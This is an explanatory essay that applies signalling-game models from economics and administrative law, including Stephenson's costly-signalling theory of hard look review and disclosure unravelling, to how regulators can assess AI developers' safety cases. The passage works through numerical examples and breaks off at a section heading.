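# How the threat of review can constrain a developer whose safety information the regulator cannot see: signalling models and AI safety cases

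## The reviewer's problem and the basic signalling game

A company that has built a powerful AI system usually knows far more about it than any public authority does, because its engineers trained the system, ran the tests, investigated the failures and decided which results to write up. A regulator that can approve a release, block it or punish it afterwards must rely largely on what the company shows it. The standard economic model of such situations is the signalling game, which legal scholars and political scientists have used to explain how judges with no technical training can keep expert government agencies in check. These models matter for AI because they show when the prospect of review changes how the better-informed side behaves, even if the reviewer could never have found the problem by itself.

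In the AI version, the developer makes its argument in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Nuclear power and aviation already use such documents. The developer writes the case before a major decision such as release, and a regulator may both review the case and make the decision. The system counts as unsafe until the developer makes a persuasive argument that it is safe.

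Governments have already held releases back, without much of a settled procedure. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the US government barred non-US citizens from using it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. It reportedly did so because Amazon had found a way round the model's safeguards against misuse in hacking. Anthropic could not sort its users by citizenship, so it suspended the model for everybody until the government lifted the restriction at the end of the month. Anthropic called the flaw narrow, and officials had to decide how far to believe the party that knew the model best. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies gaps in the country's regime, including access to models, independent verification of safety claims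 and the power to stop a system.

### The parts of the game

In this section, the reviewer is the body that can approve, block or punish, and the developer is the company that builds the system. Sobel (2007) sets out the simplest form of the model in *Signaling Games*. One player knows a fact, called the type, that the other does not. For an AI developer, the type might be whether the system is safe, or how much the company stands to gain from release. The reviewer cannot see the type but knows how common each type is, and this is its prior belief. The developer then sends a signal, which is an action the reviewer can observe. It might file a thick safety case or a thin one, or stay away from review altogether. The reviewer revises its belief and makes its decision. Each side's payoff can depend on the type, the signal and the decision.

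The revision follows Bayes' rule. For any given signal,

chance that the system is safe = (prior chance of safe × share of safe developers who send the signal) ÷ (that same product + prior chance of unsafe × share of unsafe developers who send it).

A signal carries information only to the extent that safe and unsafe developers send it at different rates. If every developer would file the same document whatever it knew, the document would not change the reviewer's beliefs about safety, however long it was.

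To predict what the players will do, game theorists look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. *Lecture 3* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a game theory course at MIT, defines this by three conditions. Each type of developer picks the signal that serves it best, given how the reviewer will respond. When the reviewer sees a signal that some type sends, it forms its belief by Bayes' rule and makes the best decision for that belief. When the reviewer sees a signal that no type sends, Bayes' rule cannot determine its belief, but its decision must still be the best one for some belief it could hold.

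In a separating equilibrium, different types send different signals, so the reviewer can infer the type from the signal. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal and the reviewer learns nothing from it. If all safe developers apply for approval and some unsafe ones copy them, the equilibrium is semi-separating, and an application makes the reviewer more confident that the developer is safe, but not certain.

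### How much deterrence is enough

Suppose that 80% of the systems developers want to release are safe. The reviewer's payoff is 1 for approving a safe system, −10 for approving an unsafe one, and 0 for refusing either. If a system is safe with probability p, the expected payoff from approving it is p − 10(1 − p), which is at least zero when p ≥ 10/11, or about 91%. With a prior of 80%, approving everything would give an average payoff of −1.2 per system, so with no other information the reviewer refuses every system, even though 80% of them are safe. In this example, the presumption of unsafety in a safety case follows from the payoffs and the prior.

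If every safe developer applies but only a share q of the unsafe ones do, the chance that an applicant is safe is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2q), which reaches 10/11 when q = 0.4. The figures per 100 systems are as follows.

| Share of unsafe developers who apply | Applications | Unsafe among them | Chance that an applicant is safe | Reviewer's payoff from approving them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 20 | 80% | −120 |
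| 60% | 92 | 12 | 87% | −40 |
| 40% | 88 | 8 | 91% | 0 |
| 20% | 84 | 4 | 95% | +40 |
| 0% | 80 | 0 | 100% | +80 |

The reviewer can approve applications once no more than 40% of unsafe developers still apply, even if it cannot tell which applicants are unsafe. At exactly 40% it breaks even, because the benefit from 80 safe systems equals the harm from 8 unsafe ones. It comes out ahead only if the threat of review deters more than 60% of unsafe developers.

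The same calculation is quicker in odds. The prior odds of safety are 4 to 1 and approval requires at least 10 to 1, so safe developers must be at least 2.5 times as likely to apply as unsafe ones. This rule also covers a review so burdensome that it deters some safe developers. If half of them don't apply, the reviewer can approve applicants only if no more than 20% of unsafe developers apply.

These numbers are invented, and the 40% depends heavily on them. If the loss from a mistaken approval were 100 instead of 10, the tolerable share would drop to 4%, and someone worried about catastrophe may well think even 100 is too low. If the loss stayed at 10 but 95% of systems were safe, the reviewer would approve everyone without any signal.

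The example also assumes that developers know their own type, which is a large assumption for AI. Buhl and colleagues state that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities. If developers who sincerely believe their system is safe are right only nine times in ten, then even when every applicant is honest, the share of safe systems falls short of 10/11, and the reviewer should refuse them all. Better signalling cannot fix this, because the developers also don't know which systems are safe.

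Statisticians who study drug approval have found the same arithmetic. In an example from *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), ineffective drugs outnumber effective ones by twenty to one, so even if a trial lets through only 5% of the ineffective drugs, at least half of all approved drugs are ineffective. This is why there is interest in incentive-compatible tests, which a company would rather not attempt if it knows its drug does not work. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) warns that if companies can profit from bluffing, by submitting products they know to be worthless, the regulator risks being overwhelmed by such submissions.

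### What would keep an unsafe developer away

Unsafe developers need a reason of their own to stay at home, and the simplest is that applying costs money. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) builds this in from the start: a company pays to run a trial before the regulator decides how widely it may sell the treatment. Suppose, for AI, that approval is worth 100 to any developer. Preparing a respectable safety case costs a safe developer 20. It costs an unsafe one 50, because an unsafe developer has to work round its own bad test results. (These are the developer's units and have nothing to do with the reviewer's 1 and 10.)

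If the reviewer approved every application, all unsafe developers would apply, spending 50 to gain 100, and the reviewer should then refuse. If it refused every application, nobody would pay to apply. In the semi-separating equilibrium, the reviewer approves half of the applications. An unsafe developer then expects to get back the 50 it spends, so it is indifferent between applying and not applying, and 40% of unsafe developers apply. Safe developers all apply because they spend only 20 for the same expected return. An applicant is therefore safe with probability 10/11, which leaves the reviewer indifferent between approving and refusing, so it has no reason to change its approval rate. Developers' uncertainty about how strict the reviewer will be has much the same effect as a reviewer choosing at random.

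In another equilibrium of the game, the reviewer refuses every application and no developer applies. This counts as a perfect Bayesian equilibrium because the reviewer never sees an application that might change its mind. Sobel and Wolitzky both discuss refinements, which are extra conditions intended to rule out equilibria that rest on implausible beliefs. Under one of these, condition D1, the reviewer should attribute a surprise application to whichever type is more willing to make it. A safe developer would apply if its chance of approval were above 20%, and an unsafe one only if it were above 50%. The reviewer should therefore assume the surprise applicant is safe and approve it, so D1 rules out this equilibrium. Wolitzky mentions that this kind of reasoning has critics, and a cautious regulator might well decline to follow it.

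The reviewer can also do better than break even if it has commitment, the ability to stick to an announced rule when it would later prefer to depart from it. Suppose it announces that it will approve only 49% of applications, chosen at random, and can commit to this. Unsafe developers then lose money by applying, safe ones still gain, and the reviewer earns about 39 per 100 systems instead of nothing. In the basic signalling game, however, the reviewer cannot commit. Once only safe developers apply, it would prefer to approve every application, and developers who foresee this will not believe the announcement.

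### Cheap talk, costly signals and hard evidence

The result in that example came entirely from the gap between 20 and 50. Whether such a gap exists depends on the kind of message the developer sends.

Cheap talk is a message that nobody can check and that doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff. A company's bare statement that its model is safe comes close. Sobel explains that if every type of sender wants the same decision, every type will send whatever message produces it. All developers want approval, so they will all call their systems safe, and the reviewer's estimate will stay at 80%, which leads it to refuse everyone.

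Cheap talk conveys more when the two sides want partly the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that the informed party then reports, in effect, only the range in which its information falls, and that in equilibrium it can reveal more as the two sides' interests come closer together. In a standard example, a regulator chooses how widely a system may be released, on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants the width to equal the system's safety t, where every value of t on that scale is equally likely. The developer wants a width of t + 0.1, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. The developer cannot credibly report t itself, because it would always exaggerate, but it can credibly report whether t is below or above 0.3. The regulator responds with the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A developer whose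 t is exactly 0.3 would like a width of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so neither side gains by deviating. If the developer instead wanted a width of t + 0.25, it could not credibly report even which of two ranges t falls in.

A costly signal is one whose cost makes it worth sending for some types and not for others. The idea goes back to *Job Market Signaling*, in which Spence (1973) asked why employers pay for education when they cannot observe ability. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. A level y of education costs the less productive workers y in money, time and effort, and the more productive workers y/2. If employers pay 2 to anyone with an education level of at least 1.5 and 1 to everyone else, a less productive worker nets 0.5 by studying and 1 by not studying, so only the more productive workers, who net 1.25 by studying, do so. Employers then find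 that educated workers do produce 2, so their belief that education indicates productivity is self-confirming, even though education in this example does not raise anyone's output. Any other threshold between 1 and 2 would also separate the two types.

Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs less for those who have more of the hidden quality. Without it, everyone would respond to the wage offer in the same way and education would reveal nothing. Even with it, the sorting can be pure waste. If half the workers are of each type, employers who could not tell them apart would pay everyone 1.5, which is more than either type nets once signalling begins. A safety regulator may still find signalling worth its cost, because it results in fewer unsafe systems on the market, a benefit that Spence's workers do not get.

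Hard evidence is evidence that its holder can withhold but cannot fake. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can prove by playing that she has at least a certain level of skill, but cannot prove that she plays no better, since she might have fumbled on purpose. Similarly, an AI system that completes a dangerous task in a test has shown that it can, but one that fails may have had a poor test. This makes it hard for developers to prove that their system is not capable of serious harm.

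Real documents seldom fit any of these categories exactly. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, places most communication between two extremes, one where lying has no drawback for the liar and one where lying is impossible. People can misreport, but they risk an audit or have to do the work of falsifying the numbers. A single safety case probably covers most of that range, from assurances that anyone could type to test logs that would be troublesome to forge.

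### From courts and agencies to regulators and developers

Later work applied signalling models to judicial review. American judges are mostly generalist lawyers, but they review regulations written by agencies full of scientists and economists. Under hard look review, a court largely leaves the merits of a regulation alone and asks whether the agency has explained it adequately. Critics objected that a judge who cannot assess the policy cannot assess the explanation either. Stephenson (2006), in *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*, accepted this but argued that requiring an explanation could still inform the court, because a adequate explanation is costly to produce. Dragu and Board (2015), in *On Judicial Review in a Separation of Powers System*, then examined how review by a non-expert court affects the information available to the policymakers themselves.

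Most of the model carries over easily to AI. The regulator takes the role of the court, and the AI developer takes the role of the agency. The developer's release of a system replaces the agency's regulation as the decision under review, and the safety case replaces the agency's written record.

Stephenson assumes that a court is more likely to find a policy acceptable when the agency values it highly. This is plausible for a public body with a statutory mandate, but it carries over less well to an AI developer. A company values a release largely for the revenue, and a dangerous system may sell as well as a safe one, perhaps better if customers are paying for the capabilities that make it dangerous. In this respect the developer resembles the drug company in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, which wants its licence whether or not the drug works. The reviewer's position also differs, perhaps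 helpfully, because a court waits for an aggrieved party to sue and then reads the record, whereas a regulator can hire specialists and investigate for itself if the law allows it.

The threat of review might change a developer's behaviour in four ways. First, a demand for a thorough explanation means that seeking approval takes effort, and on Stephenson's account a court can infer from an agency's willingness to make that effort how much the agency expects to gain. Second, when evidence can be verified, a reviewer that assumes withheld evidence is unfavourable can lead a developer to disclose what it would rather have kept back. Third, inspection backed by penalties makes false claims risky for the developer. The risk depends on the detection rate, which is the probability that an inspection exposes a claim given that it is false. Fourth, a veto can change what experts inside an organisation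 tell their own leaders before anything reaches the reviewer. Dragu and Board find that decisions may be better informed as a result, even when the court holding the veto is not an expert.

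## Costly explanations as signals

Stephenson argues that a court can learn from an agency's explanation without understanding it, if the explanation was expensive to produce and the court and the agency tend to value the same regulations.

In his running example, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency, is considering a limit on a pollutant. OSHA knows how many lives a year the limit would save, but the court knows only that the number is between 0 and 20, with every number equally likely. OSHA thinks the limit is worth its cost if it saves at least 12 lives, while the court would want at least 18. When OSHA adopts the limit, the court can infer that the number is at least 12. That makes the average 16, so the court strikes the limit down. But suppose OSHA also files a record so elaborate that OSHA values the resources spent preparing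 it as much as saving four more lives. OSHA would do this only if the limit saved at least 16 lives. The average rises to 18, so the court upholds the limit without checking OSHA's figures.

A court that is only slightly more sceptical than the agency does not need a record to uphold the limit. If OSHA's threshold is 6 lives and the court's is 12, OSHA's decision to adopt the limit is enough to raise the court's estimate from 10 to 13, above its threshold. Stephenson suggests that some of what judges call deference to expertise may be this kind of inference.

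### The model

Stephenson's appendix turns the argument into a signalling game with four steps.

1. Chance determines the regulation's benefit to the agency, b, and whether the agency is informed. With probability p it is informed and sees b. Otherwise it learns nothing.
2. The agency decides whether to regulate. If it doesn't, the game ends and both sides get zero.
3. If it regulates, it chooses the quality of its explanation, s. An informed agency pays s for this. An uninformed one pays (1 + t)s, because bluffing takes more work. Stephenson calls t the ignorance tax.
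4. The court sees s and nothing else. It upholds the regulation or strikes it down.

The agency spends resources on its explanation whether it wins or loses. If the court upholds the regulation, the agency gets b and the court gets b − j on average, where j measures how much more sceptical the court is than the agency. If the court strikes it down, the court gets zero. Uninformed agencies may also regulate clumsily, which lowers the benefit to both, and μ is the average benefit of uninformed regulation after that loss.

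The court upholds a regulation if it expects b to be at least j. Quality here means polish, detail and length. Stephenson assumes that judges cannot understand anything in the record, to isolate what they can learn from its cost alone. He says he doesn't believe this assumption is literally true.

### Who gains from the explanation

In the simplest case, the agency is always informed. Suppose b is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and j = 0.7. Without an explanation, the court can rely only on the average b of 0.5, which is below j, so it strikes down every regulation, including the 30% it would have upheld if it had known b.

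If the agency can explain its regulations, and the court upholds only those whose explanation has quality s or better, the agency will spend s on an explanation only when b is above s. The average benefit of the regulations that reach the court is then (1 + s)/2, which equals 0.7 when s = 0.4. So the court sets its standard at 0.4, agencies with b above 0.4 spend 0.4 on an explanation, and the court upholds all their regulations.

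The court's expected gain from this is zero. Half of the regulations it upholds have a b between 0.4 and 0.7. A fully informed court would have struck these down, and the harm from them cancels the benefit from the rest. The agencies keep the whole surplus because the court demands only enough to make it indifferent between upholding a regulation and striking it down. A court that could commit to its standard in advance could do better by announcing a higher one. All amounts below are averages per potential regulation.

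| Standard the court holds to | Share of regulations that go ahead | Spent on explanations | Agencies' gain after that spending | Court's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.240 | 0.180 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.240 | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.210 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.160 | 0.020 | 0.040 |

With a standard of 0.7, the court gains 0.045, as much as it would if it could see b directly. Total spending on explanations is also slightly lower than at 0.4, because fewer agencies provide them. But without commitment, the court has trouble keeping to this standard. If an agency offers an explanation of quality 0.5, the court can infer that b is above 0.5 and so averages 0.75, and it would rather uphold the regulation. Agencies that foresee this will spend less, and the standard falls to 0.4.

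That slide depends on how the court interprets an explanation thinner than the one it demanded. Stephenson assumes the court will think that the agency misjudged the standard but is otherwise rational. The refinement D1, described earlier, gives a different answer. Suppose the standard is 0.6 and an agency tries 0.5. The agency most willing to try this is one whose b is exactly 0.6, which is too low for the court, so the court strikes the regulation down and the standard holds. By the same reasoning, any standard from 0.4 to just under 0.7 can survive. So the zero gain depends partly on how Stephenson chooses among equilibria, and a court with a reputation for treating thin records harshly might keep most of the 0.045. An AI regulator might find it easier than a court to hold to a standard, if a statute or published rule fixes that standard and the regulator cannot relax it case by case.

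### When the agency may not know the benefit

An uninformed agency expects to get μ from regulating, so it will file an explanation whenever (1 + t)s is less than μ. To prevent uninformed agencies from ever filing, the court must therefore set its standard, s, to at least μ/(1 + t). Stephenson's Proposition 1 gives three possible equilibria, and the parameter values determine which one occurs.

In one equilibrium, uninformed agencies regulate along with informed ones, and the court tolerates them. The standard is the lowest s at which the average over both groups reaches j:

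[p × (1 − F(s)) × (average b above s) + (1 − p) × μ] ÷ [1 − p × F(s)] = j,

where F(s) is the chance that b is below s. This works only if the resulting s is below μ/(1 + t), since otherwise the uninformed agencies would drop out.

In another case, only informed agencies regulate, but the court needs to know more than that they are informed. The standard is then the value of s at which the average of the b values above s equals j, as in the simple case.

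In the remaining case, requiring an explanation just good enough to deter uninformed agencies also raises the average benefit above j. The standard is μ/(1 + t), and the court's gain is positive because deterring uninformed agencies requires a higher standard than the court would otherwise need.

If b stays uniform, j stays at 0.7, and uninformed agencies don't regulate clumsily (μ = 0.5), the equilibria are as follows.

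| Chance the agency is informed (p) | Ignorance tax (t) | Standard | Who regulates | Court's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | any | 0.40 | agencies with b above 0.40 | 0 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.44 | informed agencies with b above 0.44, and all uninformed ones | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | informed agencies with b above 0.50 | 0.0125 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.40 | informed agencies with b above 0.40 | 0 |

The last two rows may seem odd at first, because making it harder for ignorant agencies to bluff leaves the court worse off. Informed agencies no longer have to put as much effort into their explanations to set themselves apart, so more regulations of middling value pass review. A court that could commit to a standard in advance would still keep the higher one.

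A more sceptical court demands a better explanation, except where the need to keep uninformed agencies out sets the standard. In the always-informed case the standard is 2j − 1, so raising j from 0.7 to 0.8 raises the standard from 0.4 to 0.6. A higher p has no effect unless uninformed agencies also regulate, in which case it lowers the standard. More expert agencies can then satisfy the court with thinner records, whereas one would expect the opposite if the quality of a record reflected the agency's understanding. A higher t lowers the standard only where the standard equals μ/(1 + t), and only until it reaches the level the court would demand of informed agencies anyway.

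A fall in μ can raise or lower the standard. Suppose uninformed agencies become clumsier and μ falls from 0.5 to 0.45, with t at zero. If 95% of agencies are informed, the standard rises slightly, from 0.437 to 0.448, because the informed agencies must make up for the extra damage. If 50% are informed, it falls from 0.5 to 0.45, because bluffing has become less attractive. If μ is at least j, the court requires no explanation.

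Stephenson's model also predicts that a more hostile court will not necessarily strike down more regulations, because agencies respond by writing better records and attempting fewer regulations. In the pure model, agencies never lose. Stephenson attributes real defeats to agencies' uncertainty about what the court wants and to courts' errors in judging how much effort a record took.

### What the critics say

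Critics of hard look review argue that agencies decide first and find reasons later. Stephenson quotes the political scientist Martin Shapiro, who wrote that agencies mostly lie to courts, presenting guesses as technical analysis and hiring more lawyers to make the result look sound. Shapiro also argued that judges lack expertise, writing that "courts cannot take a hard look at materials they cannot understand."

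All of this is consistent with the signalling theory, which requires explanations to be expensive, as the critics themselves insist they are. Stephenson points out a tension in the critics' position, since it is hard to see why agencies spend so much on records if judges learn nothing from them and simply vote their preferences. But agencies might also spend the money because judges can spot some bad analysis, and Stephenson grants that records probably convey some substance.

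The court cases Stephenson discusses don't settle whether judges treat length as a signal or assess the content. In one, a court upheld a workplace safety rule after remarking that the rule and its reasons filled 178 densely packed pages. In another, the Supreme Court called the sheer volume of a nuclear regulator's proceedings impressive. Judges who believed they were assessing the content could have written the same things. A 1992 case fits the signalling theory less well. The court struck down a single OSHA rule that set exposure limits for 428 workplace contaminants, because OSHA had not adequately explained the risk from each one. The court acknowledged that OSHA lacked the resources for 428 detailed analyses but still required them. Under the theory, a poorly resourced agency should be able to satisfy a court with less, since each page takes a larger share of its resources. Stephenson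 notes that some judges seem to make this allowance and others refuse.

Scholars also disagree about whether hard look review slows down rulemaking, a problem critics call ossification. Thomas McGarity, a prominent critic, thought that assembling the record and drafting the published justification might be the most time-consuming part of making a rule. But Stephenson cites a study by William Jordan (2000), which found that court decisions sending significant rules back rarely stopped agencies from achieving their main goals. Jordan looked only at rules that courts had sent back, so his study could not count the rules that agencies never attempted. He also acknowledged that his results could not rule out excessive analysis and delay.

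On Stephenson's account, hard look review is meant to cause some slowdown. In the simple case above, the standard of 0.4 stops 40% of regulations before they start, and a fully informed court would have rejected every one of them. It is much harder to establish whether real hard look review stops mainly bad regulations, because nobody observes the benefit of a rule that an agency never wrote. Knowing that agencies rarely lose in court doesn't answer the question, since either harmless or strongly deterrent review could produce that result.

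Some later critics, such as Gersen and Vermeule in *Thin Rationality Review*, would require much less explanation from agencies than hard look review does. If Stephenson is right, a less demanding standard would save agencies work, but courts would also lose the information that the work conveys.

### When the developer's gain is the public's loss

The theory requires the agency's values to correlate positively with the court's, though the two can disagree about how to trade lives against costs. Stephenson accepts that the signal fails if the agency cares only about things the court considers irrelevant, but he argues that it can still work if the agency has mixed motives.

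Stephenson illustrates this by giving OSHA a political motive. The limit saves between 0 and 20 lives and also brings a political benefit that OSHA values at between 0 and 20 lives. OSHA regulates if the total is worth at least 10 lives, while the court ignores the political benefit and wants at least 15 lives saved. If OSHA puts resources equivalent to 10 lives into its record, it regulates only if the total is at least 20. He calculates that the limit then saves 15 lives on average, which just meets the court's threshold.

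This calculation treats every total between 20 and 40 as equally likely. If the two benefits are independent, totals near 20 are much more common than totals near 40, and the average number of lives saved is only about 13.3. The court would still strike the limit down, and OSHA would have to spend 15 instead of 10 to persuade it to uphold the limit. Spending still raises the court's estimate, so the conclusion holds, but irrelevant motives increase the amount OSHA must spend beyond Stephenson's figure.

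With AI the problem may be worse than noise, because the capabilities customers pay for can be the hazardous ones. For example, a model that can find flaws in software is also more useful to criminals. Suppose the developer's gain b from release is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the release is worth 0.9 − b to the regulator. A regulator that demands costly explanations would then get the following results.

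| Quality of explanation required | Average gain to the developers who still apply | Average value to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

Here the requirement screens out the releases the regulator most wants and keeps the dangerous ones. The regulator would do best to ask for no explanation and approve everything. If the value were 0.4 − b, the average release would be harmful, and no explanation requirement could help, because developers willing to pay for a better explanation have more dangerous releases on average. The signal still conveys information in both cases, but an expensive safety case should make the regulator more suspicious.

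These are extreme assumptions, since much of what makes an AI system profitable also makes it useful to the public. Suppose a developer's gain has two independent parts of equal average size and spread, one from useful capabilities and one from hazardous ones. Each dollar of useful gain is worth a dollar to the regulator, and each dollar of hazardous gain costs the public w dollars. Among developers willing to pay for any given explanation, the two parts are equal on average. A costlier explanation should therefore reassure the regulator if w is below 1 and worry it if w is above 1. Since w could be close to zero for an ordinary business tool and well above 1 for a system whose misuse could cause a catastrophe, the same document could be reassuring about the first and alarming about the second.

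One way to restore the correlation is to make developers pay for the harm they cause. Stephenson compares his argument to an older theory of advertising, in which heavy spending shows that a firm expects customers to come back. A firm can't recover that spending on a bad product, because customers who dislike it don't return. An AI developer that expects to pay for accidents is in a similar position. In the example with two kinds of gain, if w is 3, liability would have to take away more than two-thirds of the hazardous gain before the correlation turned positive. Liability is unlikely to take away that much when the harm would bankrupt the company or can't be traced to it.

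### A document that costs an unsafe developer more

The cost condition in Spence's model of education offers a way around the correlation problem. Even if safe and unsafe developers value approval equally, a safety case can separate them if it costs less to make for a safe system than for an unsafe one.

Suppose a safety case that meets the regulator's requirement costs 2 for a safe system and 8 for an unsafe one, and approval is worth 5 to either developer. The safe developer gains 3 by filing, while the unsafe one would lose 3 and so doesn't file. The regulator can therefore approve every system that comes with a safety case, even if it understands little of the contents. This separation would survive if approval were worth 7 to the unsafe developer, which is still less than 8. If approval were worth 15 to the unsafe developer and still 5 to the safe one, the regulator could restore separation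 by doubling the requirement, which would raise the costs to 4 and 16. If both costs rise in proportion to the requirement, some level of it will separate the two types as long as approval is worth less than four times as much to the unsafe developer as to the safe one. The limit is four because the unsafe developer's costs are four times as high.

This is close to Stephenson's ignorance tax, except that the burden falls on unsafe developers rather than ignorant ones. An unsafe developer has to explain away bad results, rerun tests until they look better, or fix the system, in which case it is no longer unsafe. A safe developer can report what it found. But the difference in effort may be small if the unsafe developer has never looked hard for problems, because it has no bad results to explain away. A careless developer with an unsafe system could then produce a safety case with little effort,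 unless the regulator can tell that important tests are missing.

The cost condition also helps with an objection to Stephenson's theory that he admits he cannot fully answer. If a record works by showing that the agency is willing to spend, the agency could burn money or pay a fee instead. In the simple model, a fee of 0.4 would screen agencies just as well, and the money would go to the treasury instead of to lawyers. Stephenson suggests that judges may be better at assessing written arguments than other kinds of expense, that the system may have evolved without anyone planning it as a signal, and that records sometimes also contain useful information. For AI, a further reason to prefer a document is that a safety case can cost safe and unsafe developers different amounts, whereas a fee costs them the same and so can only reveal how much they want approval.

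### What happens when AI writes the document

AI systems can now do much of the drafting, which could lower both costs. If they fall by half, to 1 and 4, approval worth 5 exceeds either cost. Both developers then file, and the regulator learns nothing from the existence of a safety case.

In principle the regulator can respond by demanding twice as much, which restores the costs of 2 and 8. Stephenson similarly predicts that when an agency gets better at writing records, it gains an advantage only until the court notices. After that, it must produce a more impressive record to show the same commitment. Separation depends on the ratio between the two costs. At the lowest standard that deters the unsafe developer, the safe one spends 2/8 of the value of approval, or 1.25, whether drafting is cheap or expensive.

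This assumes that the regulator knows how far costs have fallen. Stephenson thinks judges can tell thousands of hours of skilled work from a couple of days' work by a few interns. AI drafting makes that distinction much less reliable. In his model with b uniform and j = 0.7, suppose an explanation that used to cost 0.4 now costs 0.2 and the court hasn't noticed. Agencies with b above 0.2 will file it, their average b is 0.6, and the court loses 0.08 per potential regulation where it previously broke even. Stephenson also observes that agencies have an incentive to overstate how hard it is for them to produce records, because a court expects less from an agency that finds it hard. An AI developer has a similar incentive to understate how much of its safety case its own models wrote.

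Search warrants are a partial comparison. Stephenson discusses the claim that police searches under warrant succeed so often because the trouble of applying for a warrant deters officers from pursuing weak leads. If that is right, letting officers apply by telephone should lead to more unsuccessful searches. Stephenson warns that this would be hard to test because places that choose to allow telephone applications may differ in other ways that affect search results.

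The more serious danger is that AI lowers the unsafe developer's cost by more than the safe developer's. An AI system that writes persuasive explanations of awkward results may be most useful to the developer with many such results. If the costs fall to 1 for the safe developer and 1.2 for the unsafe one, the regulator can still separate the two, but only with a requirement that makes the safe developer spend at least 4.17 of the 5 that approval is worth. If the costs become equal, no requirement separates them, and if extra pages cost nothing, a safety case of any length is cheap talk.

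Whether the signal survives free drafting therefore depends on the source of the difference in costs. Suppose drafting accounts for 1 of the safe developer's cost of 2 and 1 of the unsafe developer's cost of 8, and experiments and repairs account for the rest. Free drafting reduces the costs to 1 and 7, and the safety case still separates the two developers. If drafting instead accounts for most of the unsafe developer's 8, making it free could remove nearly all of the difference. A regulator that wants the signal to last should ask for work that an unsafe developer would find hard even with unlimited drafting help.

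### Putting pressure on a person instead

A reviewer can also influence decisions by giving someone within the approval process a reason to refuse. In colonial America, the British Crown reviewed the acts of colonial assemblies and sometimes nullified them for conflicting with English law. *Imperial Politics, English Law, and the Strategic Foundations of Constitutional Review* (2019) formally models how this review affected the governors who approved those acts. Assemblies pressured governors to approve laws that went against the empire's interests. Crown review counteracted this pressure because governors who wanted to avoid royal reprisal had a reason to veto such laws.

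In the model, the Crown does best to consider both whether a law conflicts with English law and whether it dislikes the law's substance. Considering both gives governors the strongest incentive to veto laws the Crown considers undesirable. The Crown gained more control over colonial policy, though far from complete control.

This incentive comes from the fear of reprisal, so it would not weaken if explanations became easier to write. The nearest equivalent in an AI company would be a named executive who must approve each release and would personally suffer if the regulator later found it unacceptable. A serious weakness of this comparison is that the Crown could read a colonial law and decide whether it objected, while an AI regulator that reads a safety case may still not know whether the system is dangerous. The executive would have less to fear if the regulator were unlikely to discover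 a bad decision.

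## Evidence that can be withheld but not faked

The court in Stephenson's model cannot understand the record, so it learns only from the resources spent producing it. A reviewer that can verify at least some evidence can also ask why other evidence is missing. Economists have found that developers in this situation may voluntarily show even unflattering evidence, because the reviewer assumes something worse about any developer that shows nothing.

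### How silence unravels

Suppose every AI system has a safety score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. The developer knows its system's score and can either prove it or stay silent. The higher the regulator believes the score to be, the wider the release it allows, and every developer wants the widest release it can get.

If no developer proved its score, the regulator would treat every system as a 50. Every developer above 50 would then gain by proving its score. Once they do, the silent developers have scores from 0 to 50, and the regulator treats them as 25. Now the developers between 25 and 50 gain by proving their scores, which lowers the estimate for the rest to 12.5, and so on. If the regulator treats silent developers as having score x, everyone above x discloses and the remaining developers average x/2. The regulator's estimate is correct only if x = x/2, so x must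 be 0. All developers except those with the worst score therefore disclose, although no rule requires it.

Economists call this unravelling, and Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. *The Market for Lemons and the Regulator's Signalling Problem* (Long, 2023) works through the same steps for used cars whose sellers can get a free certificate of quality. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) sets out the original argument's logic and the obstacles that later economists found. Unravelling requires all of the following conditions.

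- Developers can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.
- Every developer has the evidence, and the regulator knows that it does.
- Showing the evidence costs nothing. In Long's model, a fee worth 10 points on the 0 to 100 scale keeps everyone below 20 silent, and a fee above 50 keeps everyone silent.
- In any group of developers that the regulator cannot tell apart, at least one would be strictly better off proving its score.
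- The regulator draws the right conclusion from silence, and developers expect it to.
- Developers cannot bind themselves in advance to keep quiet.

Ali and colleagues examine what happens when nobody gains by revealing everything. For example, if a seller knew that a buyer valued a good at 80, it would charge 80 and the buyer would gain nothing. If the seller knows only that values are evenly spread between 0 and 100, its best price is 50, so a buyer who values the good at 80 and stays silent gains 30. Ali and colleagues show that in games like this almost any outcome, from full disclosure to none, can occur in equilibrium. An AI developer would be in the buyer's position if the regulator set licence conditions as burdensome as the developer could bear. The developer would gladly prove that its system was safe, but would have no reason to prove that the release was highly valuable to it.

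The condition about strict gains can also fail when the regulator can only approve or refuse. Suppose it wants to approve systems that score at least 60. Systems whose developers stay silent average at most 50, so it refuses them, and every developer at 60 or above proves its score. The regulator gets every decision right, even though it never learns the scores of the systems it refuses. Now suppose it wants to approve systems that score at least 40. If every developer stays silent, the average is 50, so the regulator approves all the systems and no developer has a reason to prove its score. Two-fifths of the systems it approves then score below 40. There is also an equilibrium in which every developer at 40 or above discloses its score and the regulator refuses the rest, and the players could settle on either. A presumption that systems are unsafe until the developer shows otherwise removes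 the silent equilibrium.

### When the developer may have nothing to show

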